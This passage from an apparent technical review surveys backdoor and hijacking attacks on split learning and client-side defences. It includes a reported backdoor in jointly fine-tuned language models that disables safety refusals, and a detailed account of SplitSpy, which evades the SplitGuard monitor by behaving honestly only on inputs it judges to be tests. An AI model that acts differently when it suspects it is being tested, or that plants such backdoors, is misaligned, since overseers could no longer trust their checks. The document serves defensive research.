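The client therefore receives a scaled-down gradient from the agreed task and none from the poisoned loss. The poison affects the client only indirectly, by changing the server's layers, so the attack is a weak test of what a server can do by steering the client.

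This also helps explain the attack's success on MNIST. Tajalli and colleagues suggest that a few convolutional layers preserve the trigger in such simple images even if those layers were never trained on it, so the poisoned server layers can respond to it. Handwritten letters gave almost the same result as digits. The attack still did poorly on Fashion-MNIST when they cut it to five classes, so the number of classes was not the reason for the poor result.

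### A direct comparison

Xi and colleagues tested the earlier attacks and a new one of their own, IBAS, on CIFAR-10, where the unattacked network reached 87.2% accuracy. IBAS uses no discriminator. The server trains a "parrot" model on public images to imitate the client's layers, again by freezing its own layers and training the parrot to work with them. In each batch, the server then replaces one of the client's activations with the parrot's activations for a triggered image, changes the corresponding label to t, and returns the gradients of the resulting loss. In a batch of 32, the other 31 images still train the network on the agreed task.

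The table gives their results for a small visible patch. The first row is an ordinary attacker who can poison the training data directly.

| Attack | Normal accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | 86.2% | 99.1% |
| Surrogate client | 80.4% | 11.9% |
| Autoencoder | 10.5% | 92.4% |
| *Chronic Poisoning* | 38.7% | 83.8% |
| IBAS | 86.2% | 96.9% |

With three other triggers, IBAS succeeded in 78% to 99% of cases and lowered accuracy by at most three points. The autoencoder's 92.4% does not indicate a working backdoor, because the network's accuracy on ten classes was only 10.5%, little better than guessing.

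The comparison confirms that the surrogate client attack fails on CIFAR-10, but it contradicts *Chronic Poisoning*, which reported 88.2% accuracy after its attack. Timing may explain part of the gap. Yu and colleagues trained honestly for 50 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10 before implanting the backdoor, while Xi and colleagues normally start attacks in the eleventh epoch. Training against a discriminator is also sensitive to its settings, and researchers seldom tune a competing method as carefully as their own. The attack can probably work, but how little accuracy it loses seems sensitive to the experimental setup.

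IBAS depends on a good imitation of the client. When the client had three convolutional layers, the attack with the small patch succeeded 14% of the time with a one-layer parrot and 94% with a two-layer one. A server that doesn't know the client's depth can train deeper and deeper parrots until the loss stops falling. Xi and colleagues argue that existing detectors would struggle to notice IBAS, but they report no test against one.

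### A backdoor without a false gradient

Pu and colleagues showed that a server can plant a backdoor without hijacking the client. Their attack, Dullahan, works on label-private split learning. The server returns honest gradients throughout and records the activations it receives. It then trains a surrogate of the client's layers on public images, using a discriminator to make the surrogate match the client. FSHA instead uses a discriminator to change the client's layers, which Dullahan leaves as they are.

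The server uses the surrogate to find which activations the trigger changes most. It lacks the labels, so it sorts its own outputs into clusters, one per class, and uses public examples of the target class to identify that class's cluster. It then retrains its own layers to map the trigger's activations to the centre of that cluster and leave other outputs unchanged.

Across three networks and three image datasets, the attack success rate ranged from 75.4% to 100%, and normal accuracy fell by at most 1.18 percentage points. The attack worked even when the surrogate imitated the client's layers poorly. In one test on CIFAR-10, a network that used the surrogate in place of the client's layers reached 55.48% accuracy, compared with 81.30% for the original.

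Dullahan weakens the argument that a server must teach the client's layers to encode the trigger. Honestly trained layers often preserve enough of the trigger, and the server's main difficulty is finding out how the trigger appears in the activations. Steering the client should matter more when its layers would otherwise discard the trigger. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues had higher success on all four datasets when the client held an extra residual block, whereas the attacks of Tajalli and colleagues generally did worse with deeper cuts. But the client in Yu and colleagues' *Chronic Poisoning* never held more than one residual block, so there is little evidence for deep client networks.

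The risk extends beyond image classifiers to language models. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) studied models that several parties fine-tune together, each holding some of the layers. A party with only a middle section planted a backdoor by altering its own layers, as in Dullahan. When the trigger was present, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 80% to 6%. The backdoor still worked in about 60% of cases after further safety training.

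### Why secrecy does not protect the model

None of these attacks needs to recover a private example. The server uses public data of the same kind, so a defence that only makes reconstruction harder may not stop it from planting a backdoor. Dullahan succeeds even though the client keeps its labels secret. Encrypting the activations would prevent the server from using them to imitate the client, but encryption alone doesn't force the server to compute the agreed gradient or stop it from tampering with its own layers.

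Checking the returned gradients protects the client against only some of these attacks. *SplitOut* detected the attack from *How to backdoor split learning* in every run, but it did not test attacks that begin after a period of honest training, like the one in *Chronic Poisoning*. In Dullahan, every gradient the client receives is genuine, so even a perfect gradient check would find nothing. The client would also need assurance about the server's finished layers.

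Much recent work on backdoors guards against malicious clients rather than malicious servers. *SecureSplit* relies on the server to filter out poisoned activations, so it doesn't help if the server is the attacker. *ZORRO* (2025) assumes that the server won't collude with malicious clients because its reputation would suffer if the attack became public. That risk deters a server only if someone is likely to find the backdoor, and the best of these attacks barely change normal accuracy, which is the figure a client is most likely to check.

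## Client-side noise, penalties and architecture changes

A client can change its own side of the training without the server's consent. It can add a penalty to its loss, add noise to its weight updates or activations, compress its data beforehand, or choose a different kind of network. Shabbir and colleagues point out that such protections often assume a semi-honest server. The client applies them without knowing whether the server has returned a gradient for the agreed task, so a measure strong enough to obstruct a hijacking attack may also obstruct the agreed training.

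### A penalty on distance correlation

Images that look alike usually produce similar activations, which helps anyone trying to reconstruct the images from the activations. *NoPeek* (Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues, 2020) proposes training the client's layers to weaken this link, measured by distance correlation. For each batch, the client tabulates the distance between every pair of inputs and between every pair of activations. It centres both tables by subtracting row and column averages, then computes how closely they agree. The result lies between 0 and 1 and, with unlimited data, is 0 only if inputs and activations are statistically independent.

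The network then minimises the combined loss

α₁ DCOR(X, Z) + α₂ TASK(Y, Ŷ),

where X is the batch of inputs, Z the activations, DCOR their distance correlation, and TASK the agreed loss on the labels Y and predictions Ŷ. Raising α₁ favours privacy, and raising α₂ favours accuracy.

Vepakomma and colleagues designed the penalty to defend against an attacker who has some private images and their activations and trains a decoder on these pairs. When they tested this attack on UTKFace, most of the decoded faces were unidentifiable and resembled the dataset's average face. The network still classified faces with 82% accuracy, whereas uniform noise strong enough to block the decoder reduced accuracy to chance. However, they list "malicious training" among the threats they don't consider.

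Pasquini and colleagues tested the penalty against FSHA. The client can compute DCOR alone, because it depends only on the client's data and layers, but the other term reaches the client through the returned gradient g. The client's update becomes

w ← w − ηJᵀ(α₁ ∂DCOR/∂z + g).

Although the client sets α₁, the server can change the balance between the two terms because it sets g. Multiplying g by a factor c has the same effect on that balance as dividing α₁ by c.

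In the test on MNIST, a penalty weight of 100 did not affect the attack. Pasquini and colleagues then raised the weight as far as 10,000 and found that very high values did block the reconstruction. They argue that such a heavy penalty would also make honest training impossible or extremely slow, although they report no accuracy measurements to confirm it. When they multiplied the adversarial loss by 25, the attack succeeded even at the highest penalty weights. By the rule above, this factor reduces a weight of 10,000 to an effective weight of 400. The server can choose the factor without knowing α₁, by raising it until its discriminator can no longer distinguish the client's activations from the encoder's outputs.

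Gradient clipping would stop the server from scaling its loss without limit. The client sets a maximum length and shrinks any longer returned gradient to it. Suppose the penalty contributes a gradient of length 10 and an honest server returns one of length 1. Clipping at 1 blocks the 25-fold increase and leaves the honest gradient intact, but the penalty's gradient is still ten times as long, so the network learns little of the agreed task. If the client lowers the penalty enough for honest training to work, a forged gradient of length 1 also works. Clipping also shortens any unusually large honest gradient, which slows learning further. Pasquini and colleagues mention the loss of accuracy but don't measure it.

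A more careful server could satisfy the penalty instead of outweighing it, because low distance correlation doesn't guarantee that the activations are hard to invert. For example, reversing the digits of four-digit numbers turns 1234 into 4321 and 1235 into 5321. Neighbouring numbers end up far apart and the correlation almost vanishes, but anyone who knows the rule can recover every number.

Pasquini and colleagues showed that neural networks can learn such codes for images. They trained an encoder and decoder on CelebA to minimise the distance correlation plus 50 times the reconstruction error. After 10,000 iterations, the distance correlation was as low as in a network trained only to reduce it, and the decoder could still recover the faces. A server could use this encoder as the target in FSHA, and the client's penalty would then no longer oppose the attack. The experiment shows that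 a suitable target exists, but not whether forged gradients would bring a client's layers to it.

According to Pasquini and colleagues, the penalty doesn't prevent the server from inferring a single attribute either. A yes-or-no attribute is only a small part of the information in an image, so the activations can reveal it while depending only weakly on the image as a whole. Vepakomma and colleagues offer a version that penalises correlation with a chosen attribute, such as race, but the client has to guess which attribute the server will try to infer, and the server can still scale its own loss.

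### Differential privacy

A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if P[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record and any set S of outcomes. The privacy budget ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The term δ allows a small departure from that limit.

The usual way to train a network with differential privacy is to clip each example's gradient and add random noise before updating the weights. Gawron and Stubbings added this to the client's side of the published FSHA code and tested it on MNIST. The server forged gradients as before.

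| Budget ε | Iterations | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | Much closer to the originals than at ε = 10 |
| 10 | 10,000 | Poor, with the error still falling |
| 10 | 100,000 | Very close to the originals |
| 0.5 | 100,000 | Much less accurate, with the error still falling |

Gawron and Stubbings conclude that differential privacy can at most delay the attack. Their results at ε = 10 support this directly, but at ε = 0.5 the conclusion rests on extrapolating from a falling error curve. The strength of the privacy guarantee is also uncertain, because they give δ as 0 in one place and as one divided by the number of training images in another. The Gaussian noise they used cannot achieve a δ of 0.

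Gawron and Stubbings repeated the test on Fashion-MNIST with some classes missing from the shadow data. When tops were missing, the noise hid details such as logos but left the shapes of the garments mostly visible. When bags were missing, the images were blurrier than in the attack on an unprotected client, but no bag was reconstructed as a shoe. They suggest that the noise kept the networks from overfitting, which would mean it slightly helped the attacker.

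A tenfold delay could still protect a client that fixes the number of rounds in advance. At ε = 10, a client that stopped after ten passes through MNIST would have leaked only poor images. However, noise also slows honest training, so the client needs more rounds to get a useful model, and it normally relies on the server to report when the model is good enough. The underlying problem, according to Gawron and Stubbings, is that the attack only requires the client's layers to be able to learn, which any useful training also requires.

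The differential privacy guarantee also covers only the trained weights, not the activations the client sends to the server. It means that training would have been almost as likely to produce the same weights if any one patient's record had been missing, and it extends to anything computed from those weights alone. But the client computes the activations f(x) from both the weights and the patient's record x. For example, a client whose layers never learn and pass every image on unchanged satisfies the definition with ε = 0, because its weights reveal nothing about the data, yet its activations are the private images. Hijacking moves a real client towards this case by training its layers to preserve everything the decoder needs.

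Shabbir and colleagues list seven studies in which differential privacy alone failed to stop attacks on split learning. To protect what the server sees, the client would have to add noise to the data or the activations, which reduces accuracy far more. Semenov and colleagues calculated that a guarantee for the CIFAR-10 images themselves required a noise level of 7.1. The network had trouble learning, so they reduced the noise to 0.25, about 1/28 of the required level. They tested this against a passive attack, but the noise impairs honest training regardless of the attack.

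Gawron and Stubbings also tried removing information before training. They compressed CelebA photographs with principal component analysis, which describes data by a few directions of greatest variation, and ran FSHA for up to 100,000 iterations while the client's supposed task was to tell men from women. With only four or two components, the celebrities in the recovered images were no longer identifiable. Compression protects the discarded details however the server behaves, because the client's network never receives them. The remaining details, including those the task needs, are still exposed, and Gawron and Stubbings warn that the server might infer sensitive attributes from them.

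### Randomised activations

Mao, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Secure Split Learning against Property Inference, Data Reconstruction, and Feature Space Hijacking*, put the noise into the activations themselves. Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. At the cut layer, Mao and colleagues replace it with a randomised version called R³eLU:

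R³eLU(v) = max(0, v + z) with probability p, and 0 with probability 1 − p.

Here z is random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at 0 and long tails. The function's noise obscures how large each value is, and its random zeros obscure whether the value was positive.

Before applying the function, the client keeps only the K largest values in each list of activations and caps them at a constant C. It splits the privacy budget ε into ε_p for the random zeros and ε_l for the noise, so that ε = ε_p + ε_l. The noise has scale 2KC/ε_l, so a smaller ε_l means more noise. The probability p of keeping an activation lies between one half and e^(ε_p/K) / (1 + e^(ε_p/K)), and is higher for larger activations. A further refinement gives more of the budget to outputs that matter more for the task.

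In the experiments, the client and the server each held half of every MNIST image, or some of the features of each record in two recommendation datasets, MovieLens (films) and BookCrossing (books). Mao and colleagues report the following reconstruction errors when a dishonest server runs FSHA.

| Budget ε | MovieLens | BookCrossing | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.00027 | 0.00024 | 0.021 |
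| 0.1 | 455.6 | 500.1 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 4.49 | 6.13 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 1.92 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.91 |

The MNIST classifier reached 98.0% accuracy without the defence, 94.1% at ε = 4 and 76.6% at ε = 1. A client could apparently block the attack at ε = 4 and lose only about four points of accuracy.

The same noise would probably reduce accuracy far more in ordinary split learning, where the server has no data of its own. If K is half of the client's 64 outputs, as the published settings imply, then with C = 10 and ε = 4 the noise has a scale of 320, while no activation exceeds 10. A network could hardly learn much from such a signal, but the server in this experiment also held the other half of each image and could classify many digits from that half.

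#### A server that trains longer

Gawron and Stubbings found that the attack failed against their noisy client for 10,000 iterations but succeeded by 100,000, so the length of the attack also matters here. On the recommendation datasets, Mao and colleagues ran the attack for 5,000 epochs against the defended client and 1,200 against the undefended one. Even at ε = 8, the error stayed more than 350 times higher with the defence than without it. On MNIST, both runs lasted 9,000 epochs, so the attack might still succeed against the defended client with more training.

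The mathematics is less reassuring. Each pass through the data releases another noisy copy of every activation, and the guarantee weakens accordingly. For T iterations in which each batch contains a share γ of the data, Mao and colleagues give the total budget as

γε√(2T ln(1/δ)) + γεT(e^(γε) − 1).

With 60,000 images, batches of 32, ε = 4 and δ = 0.00001, the total privacy budget is about 0.45 after one epoch and 119 after 9,000 epochs. At 119, one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e¹¹⁹, which is no protection in practice. To keep the total fixed, Mao and colleagues suggest halving the budget at every iteration. But the noise then doubles each time, reaching over a million times its starting level after 20 iterations, and honest training can't continue with that much noise either.

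Once the client's layers have almost stopped changing, the server could average the repeated copies of each record's activations to reduce the noise. It can match the copies because both sides in this set-up hold features of the same people or images, so it knows which record each list of activations belongs to. Averaging over 100 passes reduces the noise to a tenth, but with noise of scale 320, recovering a single activation would take thousands of passes. An attacker who wants only one attribute might need fewer passes by combining evidence from all the activations. Mao and colleagues tested neither attack. They dismiss attribute inference because they say it depends on reconstruction, but Pasquini and colleagues' version infers the attribute without reconstruction, by replacing the decoder with a classifier.

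There is also some doubt about which attack produced the results. Mao and colleagues first describe FSHA correctly, with an encoder, a decoder and a discriminator, but their evaluation describes an attacker who trains an image generator against the split network and rescales gradients to do so. That description fits a separate attack by a malicious client, which Pasquini and colleagues present in the same paper as FSHA. If the MNIST pixel values run from −1 to 1, as in the original attack, an entirely black picture would have an error of about 0.45. An error of 1.9 is worse than that, which suggests that the attack's own training broke down. An attacker who adjusted the method to the noise might do better.

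### Architecture as a defence

Semenov and colleagues propose defending the client without noise or penalties by replacing its convolutional layers with fully connected ones. Their proof about rotated data doesn't cover FSHA, because the shadow dataset gives the attacker prior knowledge, so they apply the same reasoning inside the client's network.

If the client's last layer is fully connected, with weights W and a matrix of inputs A, the client sends Z = AW. As with the private data, replacing A with AU and W with UᵀW, for any rotation matrix U, leaves Z unchanged in every round of plain gradient descent. The server may know what faces look like, but it doesn't know what A should look like, so it can recover A only up to a rotation. This argument doesn't extend to convolutional layers, because their weights can't compensate for an arbitrary rotation of the inputs.

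The argument is incomplete because the server doesn't need A. FSHA's decoder converts Z directly into an image, and the rotation leaves Z unchanged. Semenov and colleagues recognise this, present the protective effect of fully connected layers as a hypothesis, and test it.

Their main evidence is the mode collapse that defeated FSHA on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which they show in images and error curves without a table of final errors. They do report the loss of accuracy, which was small on simple images. The fully connected network reached 98.42% on MNIST and 88.31% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 98.68% and 89.23% for the convolutional network. However, it needed 2.9 million weights, while the convolutional network needed about 45,000. A fully connected network with only 7,850 weights also resisted FSHA, but its accuracy fell to 92.6% and 83.8%.

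The results of Mao and colleagues suggest the opposite. Their clients for MNIST, MovieLens and BookCrossing all consisted of fully connected layers, yet the hijacking attack reconstructed the undefended clients' data with low errors, 0.021 on MNIST and below 0.001 on the other two. The recommendation data may have been easy to reconstruct, since Mao and colleagues say the records resemble one another. Even so, an ordinary reconstruction attack on the undefended MovieLens client had an error of 0.24, about 900 times that of the hijacking attack.

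Mao and colleagues published before Semenov and colleagues, so their experiments were not a reply. Uncertainty about which attack they ran also weakens the contradiction. Differences between the set-ups could matter too. Mao and colleagues' MNIST client processed half-images and used batch normalisation, which rescales values within the network and often stabilises training, and the attack may have run for much longer. Testing both kinds of client with the same implementation of FSHA would show whether the failure comes from fully connected layers in general or from the way the attacker trained against them.

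Choosing a network is harder for photographs. Semenov and colleagues recommend designs that use fully connected layers early on, such as vision transformers and MLP-Mixer. On CIFAR-10, their MLP-Mixer reached 89.29% accuracy, compared with 93.61% for a convolutional network. It resisted a passive attack, but they did not test it against FSHA. The recommended designs usually begin by cutting the image into patches and applying the same weights to each, which is mathematically a convolution. A client that holds only this first step therefore cannot absorb arbitrary rotations, which the argument requires it to do.

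Semenov and colleagues also tested only reconstruction attacks. To infer a patient's sex, a malicious server needs the client's activations to form just two groups, one for each sex. The activations' collapse into a few clusters ruined the reconstructed images, but it would not necessarily prevent this inference.

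## Detecting hijacking by sending false labels

Noise and penalties obstruct honest training as well as hijacking. A client could instead test whether the server is honest, and stop training if it is not. The test has to look like ordinary training, because the server can cheat on any test it recognises. Erdoğan and colleagues first proposed such a test in SplitGuard, where the client occasionally sends a batch with false labels.

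An honest server trains the client's layers to help predict the labels, so wrong labels should change the gradients it returns. FSHA's loss contains no label, so a server running that attack returns the same gradient whatever label the client sends.

### How a false label changes an honest gradient

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss. Its gradient with respect to the network's final scores is p − y, where p lists the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the given label and 0 elsewhere. Suppose a network sorts pictures into cats, dogs and birds, and the client sends a picture of a cat.

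| Network | Prediction p | Label sent | Gradient p − y | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | Cat | −0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Trained | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | Dog | 0.90, −0.95, 0.05 | 1.31 |
| Untrained | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | Cat | −0.67, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Untrained | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | Dog | 0.33, −0.67, 0.33 | 0.82 |

For the trained network, the false label makes the gradient about eleven times longer and turns it by 147 degrees. Backpropagation carries this difference back to the client's layers. For the untrained network, true and false labels give gradients of the same length, and over a batch with equal numbers of each class, the gradients sum to zero whether the labels are true or false. The test therefore works only after the network has learned something.

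Erdoğan and colleagues turn this into two claims about a client whose layers are learning the agreed task:

1. The angle between the gradients from falsely labelled batches and those from regular batches is larger than the angle between two random groups of regular gradients.
2. The gradients from falsely labelled batches are longer than the regular ones.

During the first epoch of honest training, the first angle exceeded the second by around 60 degrees on MNIST, 30 on Fashion-MNIST and only 10 on CIFAR-10, where the network was still much less accurate. The lengths followed the same pattern, with a smaller difference on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

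### Computing the score

The client sends no fake batches at first, while the network behaves almost randomly. After that, it makes each batch fake with a fixed probability, 0.1 in most of the experiments. To make every label in a fake batch wrong, it numbers the L classes and adds a random whole number from 1 to L − 1 to each label, wrapping around to the first class if the sum passes the last.

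When the server returns the gradient for a fake batch, the client computes the gradient of its own first layer, stores it in a set F and does not update its weights. It trains on regular batches as usual and assigns their gradients at random to two sets, R₁ and R₂, which together form the set R. Comparing R₁ with R₂ shows how much two groups of gradients differ by chance.

For any two sets A and B, let θ(A, B) be the angle in radians between the sum of the gradients in A and the sum of those in B. Let d(A, B) be the absolute difference between their average lengths. After each fake batch, the client computes

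S = [θ(F, R) · d(F, R) − θ(R₁, R₂) · d(R₁, R₂)] / [d(F, R) + d(R₁, R₂) + ε],

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Angles lie between 0 and π, so S lies between −π and π. The client then converts S into a score between 0 and 1 using the logistic function σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ):

score = σ(αS)^β.

A larger α makes the score rise more steeply with S, and a larger β lowers every score that is not already close to 1. With α = 7 and β = 1, two made-up sets of measurements give the following scores.

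| | θ(F, R) | d(F, R) | θ(R₁, R₂) | d(R₁, R₂) | S | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest server | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.998 |
| Hijacking server | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.48 |

In the honest case, S is (0.80 − 0.03)/0.9 ≈ 0.86. The fake gradients differ so much in length from the regular ones that S is close to the first angle. In the hijacked case, S is (0.040 − 0.042)/0.22 ≈ −0.01. Because the false labels made no difference, the two products nearly cancel and the score is near σ(0) = 0.5.

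Erdoğan and colleagues suggest treating scores below 0.9 as suspicious, but how strict this threshold is depends on α and β. With α = 7 and β = 1, a score of 0.9 corresponds to S = 0.31. Since S cannot exceed θ(F, R), an honest server passes only if the false labels turn the gradients by at least 18 degrees. With α = 5 and β = 2, which an early draft of *SplitGuard* recommends, S has to reach 0.58 and the minimum angle is 33 degrees.

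The score also doesn't capture part of the second claim. Because d is an absolute difference, fake gradients much shorter than the regular ones would raise the score just as longer ones do.

### Results against the original attack

A client can use several rules to decide from its scores whether it is under attack. Under the fast rule, it reports an attack as soon as one score falls below 0.9. Two averaging rules use the mean of the last 10 or 20 scores instead. Under the voting rule, the client waits for about 50 scores, divides them into groups of five, and reports an attack if most of the group averages are below 0.9.

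*Defense Mechanisms Against Training-Hijacking Attacks in Split Learning* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023), an early version of *SplitOut*, reports results for all these rules on four image collections. The results cover only the first epoch of 100 honest trainings and 100 trainings with FSHA for each collection. Every rule caught every attack, but the rules differed in how often they accused an honest server.

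| Rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Share of the epoch before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1% | 9% | 20% | 90% | 2–12% |
| Last 10 scores | 0% | 3% | 29% | 75% | 14–20% |
| Last 20 scores | 0% | 1% | 21% | 45% | 24–33% |
| Voting | 0% | 0% | 2% | 11% | 55–70% |

The fast rule is useless on CIFAR-100, where it would stop nine out of ten honest training runs. Even the voting rule's 11% false-alarm rate is high if few servers are dishonest. If one server in a hundred hijacked its clients, the rule would raise about eleven false alarms for every hijacking it detected. The error rates of zero are also uncertain, because 100 runs without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

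The early draft of *SplitGuard* reports the same false positive rates for the first three collections with α = 5 and β = 2 as the later paper does with α = 7 and β = 1. These settings put the threshold at very different values of S, so it is unclear which pair produced the rates.

In favour of the method, the first epoch is the hardest time to run it. Erdoğan and colleagues expect fewer errors later, when the network has learned more, and they propose a way to avoid some of the early ones. If the network's accuracy is A and the client falsifies a share B of the labels in a batch, the network's expected accuracy on that batch is

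A(1 − B) + B(1 − A)/L.

The second term counts the cases in which the network's wrong guess matches the false label. On CIFAR-10, a network that only guesses has an accuracy of 10% on true labels and 9% on a batch whose labels are all false. This difference is too small for a low score to be evidence of an attack. At 50% accuracy, the expected accuracy on a fake batch is 5%, so a low score is suspicious.

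The client needs a trustworthy value of A for this. In label-sharing split learning, the server reports the accuracy and could understate it so that the client blames a low score on slow learning and keeps training. A client that knows the server's architecture can estimate A by training the whole network on its own data. Otherwise, Erdoğan and colleagues suggest training a simple linear classifier on the client's activations, which gives a lower bound on A.

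### What the server has recovered by then

Detection helps only if it comes before the server can decode the data. Under the fast rule, the attacker's reconstructed images were little more than random noise when the client stopped. The voting rule gives the attacker more time, so its reconstructions of digits and clothes were better. Its CIFAR-10 reconstructions still lacked the features that distinguish one picture from another, and its CIFAR-100 reconstructions were hard even to tell apart.

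The client therefore leaks the most data under the rule that makes the fewest mistakes. On MNIST, that rule needs about 520 batches, roughly half of the 1,000 iterations after which Pasquini and colleagues found FSHA's reconstructions adequate. Erdoğan and colleagues suggest combining SplitGuard with differential privacy, because the noise, which delays FSHA but doesn't stop it, would give the client more time to detect the attack. They didn't test the combination, and the noise would also slow the learning that SplitGuard depends on.

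These comparisons cover only what FSHA's own decoder could recover at the moment of detection. The server keeps the activations it has already received and could later try other methods on them.

### Costs for the client

False labels could damage the client's model. The client discards its own updates from fake batches, but an honest server doesn't know which batches are fake and trains its layers on the wrong labels. Erdoğan and colleagues tested this with a client that held a single convolutional layer, so the false labels affected nearly the whole network. One batch in ten was fake, and every label in it was wrong. After one epoch, accuracy had fallen from 97.5% to 97.3% on MNIST and from 87.8% to 86.3% on Fashion-MNIST. It stayed at 50.4% on CIFAR-10. Fu and colleagues criticise SplitGuard for degrading honest training, which is correct in principle, but the loss was small at this rate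 of testing.

SplitGuard also increased the time per epoch by 22%, from 19.73 to 24.16 seconds. The 2023 paper reports an increase of less than 10% on all four collections. The method needs little memory, because the client only keeps running sums and average lengths for its three sets. One stored gradient took up 2.3 kilobytes in the experiments.

A client must also control how its data and labels enter the training. A hospital that writes its own software has this control, but the users of a phone app don't if the app's developer runs the server and writes the client's code. Erdoğan and colleagues concede that SplitGuard would then have to be part of the phone's operating system, and that the developer could still bypass it by writing a training library from scratch.

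### Why the client's own classifier is not enough

A client with true labels might seem able to detect hijacking more simply, by training a small classifier on its layers' activations and checking whether it predicts the labels. If the layers were learning something other than the agreed task, the classifier would presumably do badly.

Erdoğan and colleagues found that this check failed to detect a server that trained on random labels. The classifier learns from the client's true labels, so it can use any class information left in the activations. A few convolutional layers usually preserve much of an image, even without training for the task. Good accuracy therefore shows that the activations are informative, which is true whether the layers were trained honestly or hijacked.

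This check was not tested against FSHA, but it should be even less useful there, because activations detailed enough to reconstruct an image generally also let a classifier recognise it. SplitGuard avoids the problem by examining the gradients, which depend on what the server is training the client's layers to do.

### Mixing the two goals

SplitGuard detects FSHA because the attack ignores the labels, so an obvious way for the server to try to evade detection is to use them. In one test by Erdoğan and colleagues, the server returned the gradient of an equally weighted average of the FSHA loss and the agreed classification loss. SplitGuard still detected all 100 attacks on each of the four datasets, whichever decision rule the client used.

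A more refined version of the attack can still evade SplitGuard. *URVFL* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) built labels into the discriminator of a hijacking attack on vertical federated learning, a close relative of split learning in which several parties hold different features of the same records. The attack's average score stayed above SplitGuard's threshold of 0.9.

Backdoor attacks that preserve the agreed task may also be hard to detect this way. For example, in the IBAS attack, almost every image in a batch still trains the network on the agreed task, so false labels would change most of the gradients just as they would with an honest server.

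### SplitSpy: recognising the false labels

Erdoğan and colleagues argued that an attack could escape SplitGuard only by learning a lot about the agreed task, which would probably weaken the attack, or by using a different loss for each label. SplitSpy, the adaptive attack that Fu and colleagues published in 2023, trains the client's layers in neither way. Its server behaves honestly on the examples it judges to be tests and runs FSHA on the others.

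The server trains an honest classifier alongside the attack and compares its prediction for each example with the label the client sent. A strong disagreement suggests a false label, so the server returns the gradient of the agreed loss. For the remaining examples, it returns FSHA's gradient. The client compares the two kinds of gradient, finds the large difference it expects from an honest server, and computes a high score.

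Fu and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, with the client sending fake batches at three different rates and falsifying between a quarter and all of the labels in them. FSHA scored low throughout. SplitSpy generally scored as high as an honest server on all three datasets, even in the first hundred steps after the tests began, and its later scores were generally very close to 1. The evidence is score curves, not detection rates over many runs, but the curves for SplitSpy and honest training overlap so much that no threshold would reliably separate them.

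The deception worsened the attacker's reconstructions only slightly, if at all. On CIFAR-10, their mean squared error was between 0.15 and 0.18 both for SplitSpy and for FSHA on an undefended client. When SplitGuard stopped FSHA, the error was 0.53.

Fu and colleagues also tried to strengthen SplitGuard, which counts a whole batch as fake even if the client changed only some of its labels. This makes fake and real gradients harder to compare. On CelebA, with a quarter of the labels false, some honest scores fell into FSHA's range. Sorting the gradients by example instead of by batch put honest scores well above FSHA's, but SplitSpy still scored like an honest server.

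### Can the client hide the test?

Erdoğan and colleagues suggested falsifying fewer labels, since a server might notice an unusually high error on a fake batch. On MNIST, with a network that is 98% accurate, four false labels in a batch of 64 lower the expected accuracy on that batch only to about 92%. The server could attribute that drop to chance, and their scores for an honest server were still close to 1 at this setting.

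This disguise works against a server that examines whole batches, but SplitSpy examines each example separately. The predictions of a classifier with 98% accuracy will differ from about one of the 60 correct labels in the batch and from nearly all of the four false ones. The server can return honest gradients for all five or so of these examples, without working out which are tests, and still use the other 59 for the hijacking. Sending fewer false labels makes each test batch less conspicuous, but it also leaves the attacker more examples to train on.

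Erdoğan and colleagues' second answer was that the client might notice a server that discovers the tests late, because its gradients would switch from hijacking ones on the early tests to honest ones on the later tests. But SplitSpy scores high from the start of testing, so the client would see little change.

The client's best remaining option is to keep its labels to itself, as in label-private split learning. Erdoğan and colleagues strongly recommend this, because the server can't compare its predictions with labels it never sees. Fu and colleagues reply that a server can infer the labels from the gradients the client sends it, and then run SplitSpy as before. They cite an earlier attack that inferred 97.5% of labels correctly after one epoch of training, but they did not test SplitSpy with inferred labels.

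SplitGuard's slowest rule reached its decision after 55% to 70% of the first epoch, so an attack that needs a full epoch to learn the labels could come too late. But the server may not need the labels. It still receives a gradient from the client's last layers, and the cross-entropy example above suggests that this gradient will be unusually long when the label is false. The length alone might reveal a test. Keeping the labels private makes the server's task harder, but without an experiment it remains open whether that is enough to protect SplitGuard.

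Better settings would not solve this problem for clients that share their labels with the server. SplitGuard works only once an honest network reacts strongly to a false label. By then, the server can train such a network itself and observe the same reaction before deciding which gradient to return. A high score therefore shows that the server treated the suspected tests honestly, but not how it treated the examples it considered genuine. Any check that relies on special inputs would have the same weakness if the server can identify them.

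SplitGuard still has some value against a server that runs plain FSHA and doesn't expect a test, and it detected every such attack in the experiments. But the method is public, so a client can't count on facing such a server. SplitSpy also leaves evidence, because it has to keep sending forged gradients for most regular examples to train the client's layers. Gradients Scrutinizer, which Fu and colleagues proposed together with SplitSpy, and *SplitOut* look for signs of the attack in those gradients, so the client never has to send a false label.

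## Detecting hijacking by watching the gradients

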